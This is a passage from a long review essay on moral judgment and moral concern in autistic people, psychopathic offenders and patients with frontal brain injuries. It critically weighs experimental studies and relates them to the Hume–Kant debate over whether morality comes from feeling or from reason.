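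Autistic adults show a mostly similar pattern. In *Moral judgment in adults with autism spectrum disorders*, Zalla, Barlassina and colleagues (2011) asked autistic and non-autistic adults about acts that were immoral, unconventional (such as drinking tomato soup out of the bowl at a dinner party) or disgusting. The autistic adults separated moral rules from conventions and took harm no less seriously than the others. But they rated the unconventional and disgusting acts as more serious than the non-autistic adults did, and did not rate immoral acts as worse than disgusting ones.

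Autistic people's moral judgments are often more developed than the reasons they give for them. When Shulman and colleagues (2012) showed autistic and non-autistic participants familiar schoolyard misdeeds, the autistic participants more often cited a simple rule, such as "you can't do that", and thought of fewer situations in which the same behaviour would be acceptable. Fadda and colleagues suggest that autistic people may apply learned rules rigidly to make up for difficulty in understanding other people's minds. Margoni and Surian think autistic people rely on what they can see, such as the outcome of an act and the victim's reaction. But a person can know why something is wrong and still be bad at explaining it on demand, so a limited explanation is weak evidence of limited moral concern.

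### Intention and outcome

Harder tests separate what someone meant to do from what happened. In one story, recounted by MIT News, Janet and a friend are kayaking among jellyfish, and the friend asks whether to go for a swim. Janet has just read that the local jellyfish are harmless, so she says yes. A jellyfish stings the friend, who dies. The standard design combines two beliefs with two outcomes to make four versions of a story like this one.

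| What Janet believes | The friend is unharmed | The friend dies |
|---|---|---|
| The jellyfish are harmless | Neutral act | Accidental harm |
| The jellyfish are deadly | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |

In *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, Moran, Young and colleagues (2011) gave 24 such stories, six of each type, to 13 autistic and 15 non-autistic adults. Participants rated each act from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible). The full story stayed on the screen so they didn't have to remember it. The autistic adults had an average IQ of 120 and had done about as well as non-autistic adults on a written false-belief test.

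The two groups rated neutral acts, attempted harm and intentional harm similarly, but the autistic adults judged accidental harm less permissible than the non-autistic adults did. Non-autistic adults rated attempted harm as clearly worse than accidental harm, while the autistic adults' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. Moran and colleagues concluded that autistic people put too little weight on innocent intentions and, as a result, too much on bad outcomes.

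The published statistics imply a very large gap between the groups' judgments of accidents, about 1.1 standard deviations, but with so few people the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.9. In groups of this size, an observed gap must be at least about 0.8 to reach significance, so studies that find a significant difference will tend to overstate the true gap.

Baez, Rattazzi and colleagues (2012), in *Integrating intention and context*, used the same design and number of stories as Moran's team in Buenos Aires, and found no significant difference in judgments of accidents or anything else. They compared 15 non-autistic adults with 15 adults who had Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis that clinicians then gave to autistic people without an early delay in language. Baez and colleagues suggest that Moran's team found a difference because some of its participants had weaker verbal skills.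 Those participants' group had an average IQ of 120, which makes this explanation less plausible, and chance could explain the disagreement just as well. If the true gap were half a standard deviation, a study with 15 people per group would miss it about three times in four.

Someone who judged only by outcomes would excuse Janet for sending her friend among jellyfish she thought were deadly, provided the friend came back unhurt. Moran's autistic participants condemned such attempted harms about as strongly as everyone else did, so they must have used the information about intention. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay*, a theoretical paper on emotion and mind-reading in moral judgment, presents a model that predicts the opposite and suggests two reasons the prediction may have failed. The stories state the harmful intention outright, so nobody has to infer it, and an attempted harm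 involves no injury to weigh against the intention, whereas in an accident an innocent belief has to outweigh a death.

If this is right, the autistic participants understood what Janet believed but gave it less weight once someone had died. But their verdicts have at least two other possible explanations. One is that they held Janet to a higher standard of care. Moran and colleagues acknowledge that the stories vary in how reasonable the mistake is, and ask whether someone in an unfamiliar chemical factory should assume that a white powder is sugar. A person who thinks Janet should have checked what she read has still understood what she believed. Liane Young, one of the lead researchers, told MIT News that there is "no normative truth as to whether accidents should be forgiven", and that non-autistic people also disagree widely about such cases. Societies also differ over them.

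Alternatively, harm may affect autistic people more strongly. In *Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment and its cortico-limbic signatures* (2023), autistic adults recommended more punishment for accidents when the description was graphic. Graphic descriptions usually have this effect on non-autistic people only when the harm was deliberate.

None of these explanations involves caring less about victims. Someone indifferent to the friend's death would have no reason to judge Janet more harshly than other people do. If autistic people do make a mistake here, they are being unfair to the person who caused the harm.

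Harsh judgment of accidents also occurs outside autism. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* reports it in teenagers living in institutions, who even judged accidental harm to be worse than attempted harm. Those with weaker mind-reading skills showed the pattern more strongly. This supports a link between reading minds and excusing accidents, although growing up in an institution could affect both.

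Results from children are mixed. Grant and colleagues (2005) found that autistic children were as likely as other children to blame a child who meant harm more than one who meant well, whatever the outcome, and to judge injuring a person to be worse than damaging property. But Steele and colleagues (2003) found that autistic children aged 4 to 14 did not distinguish between someone who skipped a meeting without warning and someone whose bus had broken down.

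Fadda and colleagues told 30 autistic and 30 non-autistic boys about two girls who used scissors without permission. Margherita was playing and cut a small hole in her dress, while Lucia was making her mother a present and cut a big one. The researchers asked which girl was naughtier and why. Autistic boys who failed a hard false-belief test tended to say that both girls had broken the rule, or that Lucia had done more damage. The researchers scored both answers as signs of an immature morality based on obedience and outcomes. But "they were both told not to use the scissors" is a sensible answer that many parents would give. The false-belief test was also demanding for children of about ten, since half of the non-autistic boys failed it.

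Margoni and Surian conclude from the research on children that autistic people can make basic moral judgments but have trouble taking intentions into account when these conflict with outcomes. Dempsey, Moore and colleagues (2019) are more cautious in *Morality in autism spectrum disorder*, a review of 29 studies of autistic children and adults. They describe the findings as diverse and note that most of the research starts from theories in which morality depends on understanding other minds. A researcher who holds such a theory expects autistic people to have a deficit and may interpret any difference as one. Dempsey and colleagues recommend also using theories that do not assume morality depends on understanding other minds. For a later dissertation, *The Development of Morality in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Dempsey interviewed six autistic adults and found that all five moral foundations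 came up.

### Dilemmas and difficulty identifying emotions

Sacrificial dilemmas have also produced conflicting results. *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment* (Gleichgerrcht, Torralva and colleagues, 2013) found that autistic adults were more likely than others to accept harming one person to save several, and reported a weaker emotional reaction to the dilemma. Those who accepted the sacrifice were also less able to infer other people's thoughts. These results might make autism look a little like psychopathy, but Patil and colleagues (2016) used highly emotional dilemmas and found that autistic adults' verdicts were much the same as everyone else's.

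Patil and colleagues' explanation depends on *alexithymia*, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. Someone with alexithymia may notice a racing heart and a tight stomach without knowing whether they are frightened, angry or ill. The trait is separate from autism, but Kinnaird and colleagues (2019) pooled earlier studies and estimated that about half of autistic people have it, compared with about 5 per cent of non-autistic people. Simply comparing autistic and non-autistic people therefore also means comparing groups with very different rates of alexithymia.

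Patil and colleagues statistically separated the effects of autistic and alexithymic traits. People with more autistic traits were less willing to sacrifice one person, apparently because demanding social situations distressed them more. People with more alexithymic traits were more willing, apparently because they felt less concern for others. In the autistic group as a whole, the two tendencies roughly cancelled out.

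This could explain why studies disagree, since a sample with more alexithymic people would show less concern for others. It also matters for whether thinking style affects values. If low concern goes with alexithymia and not with autism itself, an unusual way of reading other people does not reduce concern for them, and studies that ignored alexithymia may have attributed its effects to autism. But autistic and alexithymic traits are correlated, so separating their effects reliably requires large samples, which studies of autism and moral judgment rarely have.

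Researchers can also separate autism from alexithymia by matching the groups in advance. Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments*, compared autistic and non-autistic people with similar levels of alexithymia. Participants read statements likely to provoke an emotion in the hearer, named the emotion, and judged whether the statement was acceptable to say. An autism diagnosis did not predict either answer. Alexithymia predicted moral judgments among the non-autistic participants but not among the autistic ones, which suggests that the autistic participants relied less on emotional information in their judgments.

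In *Dual process in moral decision making in autistic adults without intellectual disability*, Rajerison, Desnavailles and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence that people can reach the same verdict in different ways. They gave six dilemmas to 30 autistic and 31 non-autistic adults, who answered once immediately and again after 20 seconds of reflection. The dilemmas included the trolley and footbridge cases and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife.

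The two groups mostly made the same choices, both immediately and after reflection, except in their immediate answers to the Heinz dilemma. They also differed in how acceptable they found the action in a dilemma about an accidental collision, which fits Moran and colleagues' finding that autistic people's judgments diverge on accidents. Their justifications differed more often, in four of the six dilemmas. Again, the study could reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. With so many comparisons, one or two of the differences may be due to chance.

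Similar moral judgments in autistic and non-autistic people are good evidence that different minds can share values only if the two groups really do think differently. In *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively*, Bastan and colleagues (2025) tested a theory that autistic people reason more deliberately and less intuitively than others. The 24 autistic adults described their own reasoning differently than 24 matched non-autistic adults did, but objective tests showed no such difference. Autistic people may differ from others more in how they read people than in how they reason. If so, similar moral judgments in the two groups are weak evidence that minds that reason differently can share values.

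### What people do with money

Experiments with money come closer to showing how people act than judgments about stories do. Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Right temporoparietal junction underlies avoidance of moral transgression in autism spectrum disorder*, gave autistic and non-autistic people two kinds of choice. They could give up money to support a good cause, or accept money knowing that a bad cause would also benefit. Participants made some choices in private and others in public. Autistic participants were much more likely than non-autistic participants to refuse money when a bad cause would benefit.

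Hu and colleagues interpreted this as inflexibility, arguing that autistic participants followed a moral rule even when breaking it would have benefited them, and were unduly concerned about ill-gotten gains. Many autistic people would call the same behaviour integrity. The autistic writer Ada Hoffmann has objected to a widely shared study that, as she describes it, purported to show that autistic people are "too moral" and treated this as a deficit. One version of Hu and colleagues' abstract refers to "patients" with a "dysfunction" in part of the brain, while the journal's version refers to "participants" with a "difference".

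The critics have a good case, because few researchers would have called refusing the money a symptom if non-autistic people had done it more often. Rigidity and principle do differ, but this experiment does not separate them well. A rigid person would keep refusing even with a good reason to accept, whereas a principled person might accept if, for example, the bad cause would gain a penny and the participant could give a large payment to a hospital. Hu and colleagues' statistical model indicates that autistic participants gave heavy negative weight to the benefits for themselves and for the bad cause, which looks like weighing consequences. But automatically refusing nearly every offer could produce similar estimates.

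Brain scans are also inconclusive. Hu and colleagues found that activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds, carried less information specific to moral situations in the autistic group. Using a similar task, Obeso, Moisa and colleagues linked this region to conflict between moral values and money (*A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict*, 2018). If they are right, the weaker signal might just mean that the money tempted autistic participants less.

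Autistic people also seem to act less to impress others. Izuma and colleagues (2011), in *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, let people donate to charity either alone or with somebody watching. Non-autistic participants gave more when watched, but autistic participants gave about the same either way. The study was small, but if the result is correct, an autistic person's donation may reflect what they care about more reliably than other people's donations do.

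In *Autistic adults show enhanced generosity to socially distant others*, Forbes and colleagues (2024) asked autistic and non-autistic adults to divide money between themselves and people ranging from close friends to strangers. Most people give less as the recipient becomes more socially distant. The autistic adults gave more overall, mainly because they were more generous to strangers. They tended to split the money equally, however close they felt to the other person. This fits the slightly higher fairness scores and lower loyalty scores of autistic people in some questionnaire studies. Their generosity may reflect real concern for strangers, but an equal split is also the simplest rule for dividing money, and someone could follow it without thinking much about the recipient.

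A drawback of treating everyone alike is that it can mean cooperating just as readily with people who behave badly. Li, Zhu and Gummerum (2014) told 38 autistic and 31 non-autistic children stories about a nice child and a naughty one. Both groups correctly judged which was which. The children then played a prisoner's dilemma with each character, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Non-autistic children cooperated more with the nice child, while autistic children cooperated about equally with both. The autistic children either did not use their moral judgments to predict who might cheat them or did not think bad behavior was a reason to treat a child differently.

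One result counts against the view that autistic people care as much as others and differ only in how they read people. Baez and colleagues also showed their participants animations of one person hurting another, deliberately or by accident. The adults with Asperger syndrome reported less concern for victims of deliberate harm than the comparison group did. Baez and colleagues suggest that these adults had trouble inferring the intention, which the moral stories had stated outright. This explanation is doubtful, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they thought the attacker meant to hurt the victim. On a questionnaire, though, the groups did not differ significantly in concern for others.

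### The people these studies leave out

Nearly all participants in these experiments could read or follow a story, remember who knew what, and answer questions about it. Everyone with Asperger syndrome in Baez and colleagues' study had an estimated IQ above 94, and Rajerison and colleagues included only people without an intellectual disability. Hughes and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 27 per cent of autistic eight-year-olds in the United States speak few or no words or have an IQ below 50. The moral judgment experiments provide almost no evidence about what such children, or the adults they become, care about.

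Researchers can study concern without asking questions. In *Anticipatory concern* (2009), Hobson and colleagues had one adult tear up another adult's drawing in front of autistic and non-autistic children, some of whom had learning disabilities. The autistic children were less likely to look straight at the adult whose drawing was torn, and observers rated them as showing less concern. They may have cared less, or they may not have realised that the adult would be upset, since she had not yet shown any distress. Autistic people also tend to look at faces less, so a child who did not look up may still have cared.

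## Psychopathy and frontal brain injury

Autistic people may have trouble reading others, but on most tests they give other people's welfare about as much weight as anyone else does. Psychopathy seems to be the reverse. Someone with strong psychopathic traits may reason well, work out what other people want and charm them into handing over their savings, yet feel little guilt. If such people do think largely as others do, then thinking that way is not enough to make someone share most people's values.

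Clinicians usually assess offenders with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 traits from 0 to 2. The traits form four groups, called facets: interpersonal (such as charm and lying), affective (such as lack of remorse), lifestyle (such as impulsivity) and antisocial (such as juvenile delinquency). Outside prisons and hospitals, researchers mostly use questionnaires. Psychopathic traits vary by degree across the whole population, so calling someone a psychopath only means they score above some cut-off.

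This definition limits what research can discover. The checklist includes callousness, so it would be no surprise to find that people with high scores care less about others. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* reports that psychopathic offenders are more than twice as likely as other offenders to reoffend, but the checklist also gives points for a varied criminal record, so this is partly past crime predicting future crime. The definition does leave open whether people with these traits understand other minds and can tell right from wrong.

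### How well psychopathic people read others

*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants, all using performance tasks instead of self-ratings. People with stronger psychopathic traits did slightly worse at understanding what others think and feel (r = −0.13), whereas the usual picture is that psychopathic people have no trouble with this. The correlation is equivalent to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size, whose scores would overlap by about 90 per cent.

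In prison and clinical samples alone, the correlation was −0.11 and not significant. This result is only weak evidence that cognitive empathy is intact in offenders, because the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.02. Psychopathic people are probably a little worse than others at working out what someone thinks or feels, but the difference seems far too small to explain a striking lack of concern.

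Psychopathic people may also take other people's perspectives less often. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (Hauser, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier experiments in which they did about as well as others when a task told them to take someone's perspective, but considerably worse when nothing prompted them to. Most people take others' perspectives automatically. One possible reason for the difference is that people pay attention to what matters to them, and someone who doesn't care how a stranger feels has little reason to wonder about it. In that case, a difference in values would be causing a difference in thinking, rather than the reverse.

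Psychopathic traits are at most weakly related to intelligence, but the offenders in these studies often score below average. Hauser and colleagues' 60 German offenders had an average IQ of 85, which is common in prison samples. So "ordinary reasoning" describes people with psychopathic traits in general better than it describes the prisoners who supply much of the evidence.

### Moral judgments of psychopathic offenders

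*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 male offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre who scored as psychopathic with 23 who did not, and with 35 men who had no convictions. Each man answered 21 sacrificial dilemmas. Seven were impersonal, such as whether to flip a switch to divert a trolley, and 14 were personal, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge.

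All three groups accepted the impersonal sacrifices more often than the personal ones, and did not differ significantly (p = 0.81). They also gave similar answers to a questionnaire about the importance of things like keeping promises and not stealing. In a separate test, a stressful task raised the stress hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people can make normal moral judgments without normal emotional responses, and that they understand right and wrong but do not care.

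The evidence for both halves of this conclusion is weaker than the title suggests. The study included 14 psychopathic offenders, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The psychopathic men were more willing than the other groups to make the sacrifice in eight of the 11 personal dilemmas where it would benefit other people, by 20 to 40 percentage points in four of them. These differences may be due to chance, but a study this small can't show that the groups judge alike.

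Cima and colleagues did not measure how much the psychopathic offenders cared about anyone. They inferred indifference from the men's crimes and their flat response to stress. But about a third of the non-psychopathic offenders had committed murder and almost half had committed a sexual offence, and they had a normal stress response and made ordinary moral judgments too. People can evidently know that something is wrong and do it anyway without being psychopathic.

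The men may also have answered dishonestly, since patients in a secure hospital have good reason to answer as a reformed person would. Cima and colleagues included the questionnaire about promises and stealing partly to catch lying, but a man who wanted to look reformed would probably say that stealing is wrong, so his answers might not reveal a lie.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) helps with the first problem by pooling 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used sacrificial dilemmas. Others measured moral reasoning by asking people which considerations matter most in a dilemma such as Heinz's, where answers about people's rights score as more mature than answers about self-interest. Psychopathic traits correlated at 0.16 with accepting the sacrifice, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation, and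 at 0.10 with less mature reasoning, accounting for about 1 per cent. Marshall and colleagues call both relationships statistically significant in the abstract, but report a p-value of 0.11 for reasoning in the results.

Even these figures may be too high. The average correlation was 0.18 in published samples and 0.03 in unpublished ones, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Correlations also ranged from −0.41 to 0.67 across samples, which suggests that the studies were not all measuring the same thing. Still, if psychopathic people were unable to recognize moral wrongs, 23 studies should have found a much larger correlation.

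### Telling moral rules from conventions

*Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* recounts a 1995 study in which James Blair tested people in psychiatric hospitals who were legally classified as having psychopathic disorder. He used his task for separating moral rules from conventions. Autistic children mostly pass this task, but the patients had difficulty distinguishing an act like hitting someone from a breach of custom.

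According to Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, Blair's participants tended to say that acts of both kinds would be wrong whatever anyone in authority said. This was an odd mistake, because someone who thinks hitting is wrong only because of a rule should say it would be fine if the rule changed. Blair suspected they were trying to show how seriously they now took all rules. Cima and colleagues point out that young people with psychopathic traits have made the opposite mistake, treating most of the acts as permissible.

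Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that offenders could no longer look good by condemning everything. They told 109 offenders that exactly half the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked which half. Offenders with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than those with lower scores. More intelligent offenders did better, and some individual facets of psychopathy were also related to performance.

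Levy objects that the change produced a different task. Blair asked people what they themselves thought was wrong, whereas the later test asked them to predict what most people think. An anthropologist could predict the moral judgments of a society whose morality she rejects. Telling participants that the list divides in half also makes the task easier. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in scores, and that offenders with higher scores on the affective facet, which covers lack of remorse and empathy, did worse even with this help.

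The objection is a good one, but it supports the idea that a person can know what others consider wrong without caring about it. An offender who has worked out from other people's talk which acts they consider seriously wrong has learned something about their values. He can use that knowledge to predict or deceive them without sharing any of those values.

### Judging and choosing

Studies may disagree partly because researchers word their questions differently. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave ten dilemmas to 102 French students, 91 of them women. In one, poisonous fumes threaten 53 hospital patients, and the only way to save them is to divert the fumes to a room where one patient is asleep. For each dilemma, the students said whether the sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would make it.

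For every ten points higher students scored on the callous and manipulative part of a psychopathy questionnaire, their odds of choosing the sacrifice rose by about half. Their odds of judging it acceptable rose by only about a tenth, which was not statistically significant. Tassy and colleagues concluded that psychopathic traits affect what people would do more than what they think is right. The data fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because both estimates are so uncertain that the true effects could be equal.

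Tassy and colleagues also suggest that Cima's team found no difference because it asked whether each act was moral. But Cima and colleagues report asking "Would you X?", which is a question about choice. Hauser and colleagues asked offenders both questions and found no link between their total psychopathy scores and their answers, although particular facets were linked to opposite choices. The difference between judging and choosing may be real, but it doesn't explain the conflicting results.

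A larger problem is that a willingness to sacrifice one person can have different causes, as it did in studies of people without psychopathy. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes a way to separate three influences on the answers: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms about harm and care (N), and a general preference for doing nothing (I).

In one of their dilemmas, a hospital director can stop a virus from spreading by giving an infected student a medicine that will kill her. In one version the virus kills children and old people, and in another it only causes stomach cramps. In two further versions the moral norm favors acting, because the student will die unless the director takes her out of quarantine. Doing so risks spreading the virus, again with either deadly or minor effects. Someone who cares only about outcomes will decide based on how dangerous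 the virus is. Someone who cares only about the norm will always refuse to give the medicine and always take the student out. Someone who just dislikes taking action will neither give the medicine nor take the student out.

In the model, consequences settle the answer with probability C. If they don't, norms settle it with probability N, and if norms don't either, the person chooses inaction with probability I. The chance that someone gives the fatal medicine when the virus is deadly is therefore:

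C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose that C is 0.2, N is 0.3 and I is 0.5. The chance is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5), or 48 per cent. If only N changes, falling to 0.1, the chance rises to 56 per cent. In an ordinary dilemma, this person would seem more concerned about saving lives, when they have only become less reluctant to kill. The version with stomach cramps shows the difference, because the chance of giving the medicine is then just the second part of the formula, and it rises from 28 to 36 per cent even though the death prevents only cramps.

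Luke, Neumann and Gawronski applied this model to 443 people in *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* (2022). People with stronger psychopathic traits were less sensitive to moral norms, but they did not reliably differ in their sensitivity to consequences or their preference for inaction. The interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy accounted for the lower sensitivity to norms. So when psychopathic people accept a sacrifice more readily, it is probably because harming the victim bothers them less, not because they care more about the people they would save.

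### How much weight they give to harm

Questionnaires about moral concerns come closer to measuring what people care about. Marshall and colleagues pooled six studies that used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with 4,294 participants. People with stronger psychopathic traits scored lower on care (r = −0.26), and the relationship was weaker for the other four foundations. The correlation with care is modest but larger than those for dilemmas and moral reasoning.

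About half of those participants came from *Are All Types of Morality Compromised in Psychopathy?* (Glenn, Iyer and colleagues, 2009), which surveyed visitors to YourMorals.org, the website that later supplied Greenberg and colleagues' larger sample. Glenn and colleagues also asked 1,252 people how much money they would need to break each kind of moral rule, for example by burning their country's flag in private, if nobody would ever punish them. Answers ranged from "I'd do it for free" to never for any amount. The choices were hypothetical, but people were asked what they would give up for a value, not just whether they endorsed it.

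The table compares the two kinds of answer. The last two columns show how much each score changes, in standard deviations, when psychopathy rises by one standard deviation and age, sex, education and politics stay the same. Negative figures in the last column mean that people with more psychopathic traits would break the rule for less money.

| Foundation | Endorsement, pooled correlation (Marshall and colleagues) | Endorsement (Glenn and colleagues) | Price of breaking the rule (Glenn and colleagues) |
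|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.33 |
| Fairness | −0.17 | −0.16 | −0.44 |
| Loyalty | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.25 |
| Authority | −0.14 | 0.02 | −0.29 |
| Sanctity | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.11 |

People with stronger psychopathic traits endorsed authority about as much as other people did, and loyalty slightly more, but they would violate either for less money. This is some of the best evidence that people can endorse a value without giving it much weight. Some of the gap may reflect candour, since callous people may be less embarrassed to admit having a price. A general love of money can't be the whole explanation, because it should have lowered their price for violating sanctity as much as their other prices. They wanted nearly as much money as other people to violate sanctity, but a good deal less to cheat somebody. Many of the sanctity items involve disgusting acts, and people with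 psychopathic traits were about as easily disgusted as everyone else.

Another possibility is that psychopathic people understand injuries well enough but don't understand fear. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, asked 40 people how acceptable it would be to make various remarks to someone. Those with stronger psychopathic traits were more accepting of threats such as "You better watch your back" (r = 0.35). They did not score significantly lower on the moral questionnaire's care items (r = −0.13), which Cardinale and Marsh used to measure attitudes to harm.

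With only 40 people, those two correlations are too imprecise to show that fear matters more than harm. Remarks and abstract questions are also hard to compare. Cardinale and Marsh therefore wrote new dilemmas in four versions, in which an action causes physical harm, fear, both or neither. Psychopathic traits again affected judgments about causing fear and had little effect on judgments about causing physical harm. In a third study, people who were more accepting of causing fear also reported more aggression aimed at getting something they wanted.

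Cardinale and Marsh quote an imprisoned sex offender who was asked why he had no empathy for his victims. He replied that they were frightened, but "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant". If he was telling the truth, he could name what his victims felt but had little idea how bad it was, because his own fear was mild. His indifference would then come partly from an unusual emotional life, and teaching him to read faces better would not cure it.

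Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 psychopathic and 25 other offenders stories like the one in which Janet tells her friend that the jellyfish are harmless. The two groups judged attempted and intentional harm similarly, but psychopathic offenders judged accidents to be more permissible. In contrast, autistic adults in Moran and colleagues' study judged accidents to be less permissible than other people did. Young and colleagues suggest that psychopathic offenders fail to appreciate what the victim goes through, so they readily excuse harm when the intention was innocent. Their verdicts alone could be mistaken for a sign of a forgiving nature.

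### Injuries to the frontal lobes

People with psychopathy have usually been callous since childhood, so the cause is hard to identify. With a brain injury, researchers know the cause and when it happened. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps people use emotion in making decisions. Adults with damage to both sides of it often keep their intelligence but feel less empathy, guilt and embarrassment, and may start treating other people badly.

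*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six such patients with 12 people who had injuries elsewhere in the brain and 12 with no injury. The patients answered most dilemmas as the others did. In personal dilemmas, though, they were much more likely to approve of a horrible act that would save several people, such as smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find everyone in hiding. They still rejected harming someone purely for their own benefit.

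The patients' judgments therefore differed from other people's only where an emotional objection competes with a good outcome. The likely reason, as with psychopathy, is that the patients had a weaker objection to the act. But Cima and colleagues did not find this pattern when they gave psychopathic offenders the same kinds of dilemma, so the resemblance is limited. Koenigs and colleagues tested their patients only after the injuries, so they could not compare the patients' judgments with their earlier ones.

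Damage in infancy seems to have wider effects. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults with such damage. One was run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with college-educated parents and had normal basic cognitive abilities. Yet they lied and stole, showed little remorse, and did not change their behaviour when punished.

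Patients injured as adults can also behave badly, but they usually still know how people ought to behave. Tassy and colleagues cite an early report by Eslinger and Damasio of one such patient, whose social conduct had deteriorated although he kept his ability to judge. The two people injured as infants behaved badly and also reasoned poorly about moral and social problems. When they discussed dilemmas like Heinz's, they mostly considered whether the person would get into trouble, as young children do.

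Blair's theory of how children learn morality could explain the difference. As *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* describes it, a child hits someone, sees the victim's distress and finds it unpleasant. After enough of these experiences, even the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant. A child who isn't troubled by the distress doesn't learn this, however clearly an adult explains the rule. Someone who injures the same part of the brain at 40 has had decades of these experiences and can still use what they learned, much as a person who goes deaf in middle age can still speak.

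If this is right, emotional responses to other people matter more for acquiring moral understanding than for keeping it. But someone who keeps that understanding may not keep the values. Many patients injured as adults can say what a decent person would do, but no longer feel much when they fail to do it.

Two cases can't establish a theory of moral development. People with early frontal injuries who grow up kind and law-abiding have little reason to visit a clinic about their behaviour, so researchers are less likely to hear of them. The injuries may also have affected moral development indirectly. An impulsive child who can't learn from punishment may lose friends and exhaust their parents, and so miss much of the experience from which other children learn to care.

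*Arrested development* (2014), by Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, supports the importance of timing. It compared people whose injuries to this region happened while they were growing up with people injured as adults. Those with early injuries were more willing than comparison participants to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting someone for their own benefit, and people with psychopathy gave similar answers. Those with adult injuries rejected selfish rule-breaking as firmly as uninjured people did. The groups were again small, because injuries confined to this region are rare in childhood.

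## What autism and psychopathy imply about the sources of moral concern

Philosophers became interested in autism and psychopathy because the two conditions seem to bear on an old dispute about where morality comes from. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that it comes from feeling, and especially from sympathy, our tendency to be moved by what others feel. Immanuel Kant argued that it comes from reason. In one of Kant's examples, a man who needs money is tempted to borrow it with a promise he can't keep. He can work out that this would be wrong by asking whether everyone could act that way, and he can refrain for that reason, whatever he feels about the lender. Philosophers call Hume's successors sentimentalists and Kant's rationalists.

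Hume's view implies that someone who reasons well but feels nothing for others would have no moral concern, while Kant's view allows that such a person could have plenty. Jeanette Kennett thought that autistic people had moral concern without empathy, which would favour Kant. Shaun Nichols thought that psychopathic people could reason without grasping morality, which would favour Hume.

### Moral concern without empathy

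Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, started from the common view that psychopathic people are amoral because they lack empathy. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Psychopathic people have no real moral concern, and they lack empathy.
2. Autistic people also lack empathy.
3. Many autistic people nevertheless have strong moral concern.
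4. So a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopathic people amoral, and moral concern doesn't require empathy.
5. What autistic people have and psychopathic people lack is "reverence for reason", which includes recognising that other people's interests are reasons to act, just as one's own are.

One of Kennett's examples comes from Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer who once met someone sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that doing something would be better than doing nothing, but had no idea what to do. Eventually Sinclair realised that the person needed to be touched. Kennett sees Sinclair's response as showing a concern to do the right thing, whatever it turned out to be.

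The claim that many autistic people have strong moral concern has held up well, both on questionnaires and in experiments with money, but the claim that they lack empathy has not. Kennett understood empathy as imagining oneself in another person's position and coming to share their feelings as a result, so anyone who had trouble with the imagining would also fail to share the feelings. Bollard argues that people can have trouble with the imagining and still share the feelings, and Sinclair has described the difficulty as "not understanding rather than not caring". In an experiment Bollard describes, parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice, but those who did notice reacted and offered comfort just as often. In another study, autistic adults had trouble working out what people in photographs were feeling, but once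 the researchers told them, their emotional reactions were about as strong as other people's.

De Vignemont and Frith (2008), in *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, had already asked whether autism really challenges Hume. They set out the puzzle as four claims that can't all be true:

1. Empathy is the only source of morality.
2. People without empathy should therefore have no morality.
3. Autistic people lack empathy.
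4. Autistic people have a sense of morality.

Kennett rejects the claim that empathy is the only source of moral concern. According to Miller's review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 3*, de Vignemont and Frith instead suggest that some autistic people may be able to empathise, and doubt whether autistic people can tell moral rules from conventions. Their suggestion about empathy has held up better than their doubt about morality, since even autistic children who fail false-belief tests generally treat hitting as worse than breaking a custom.

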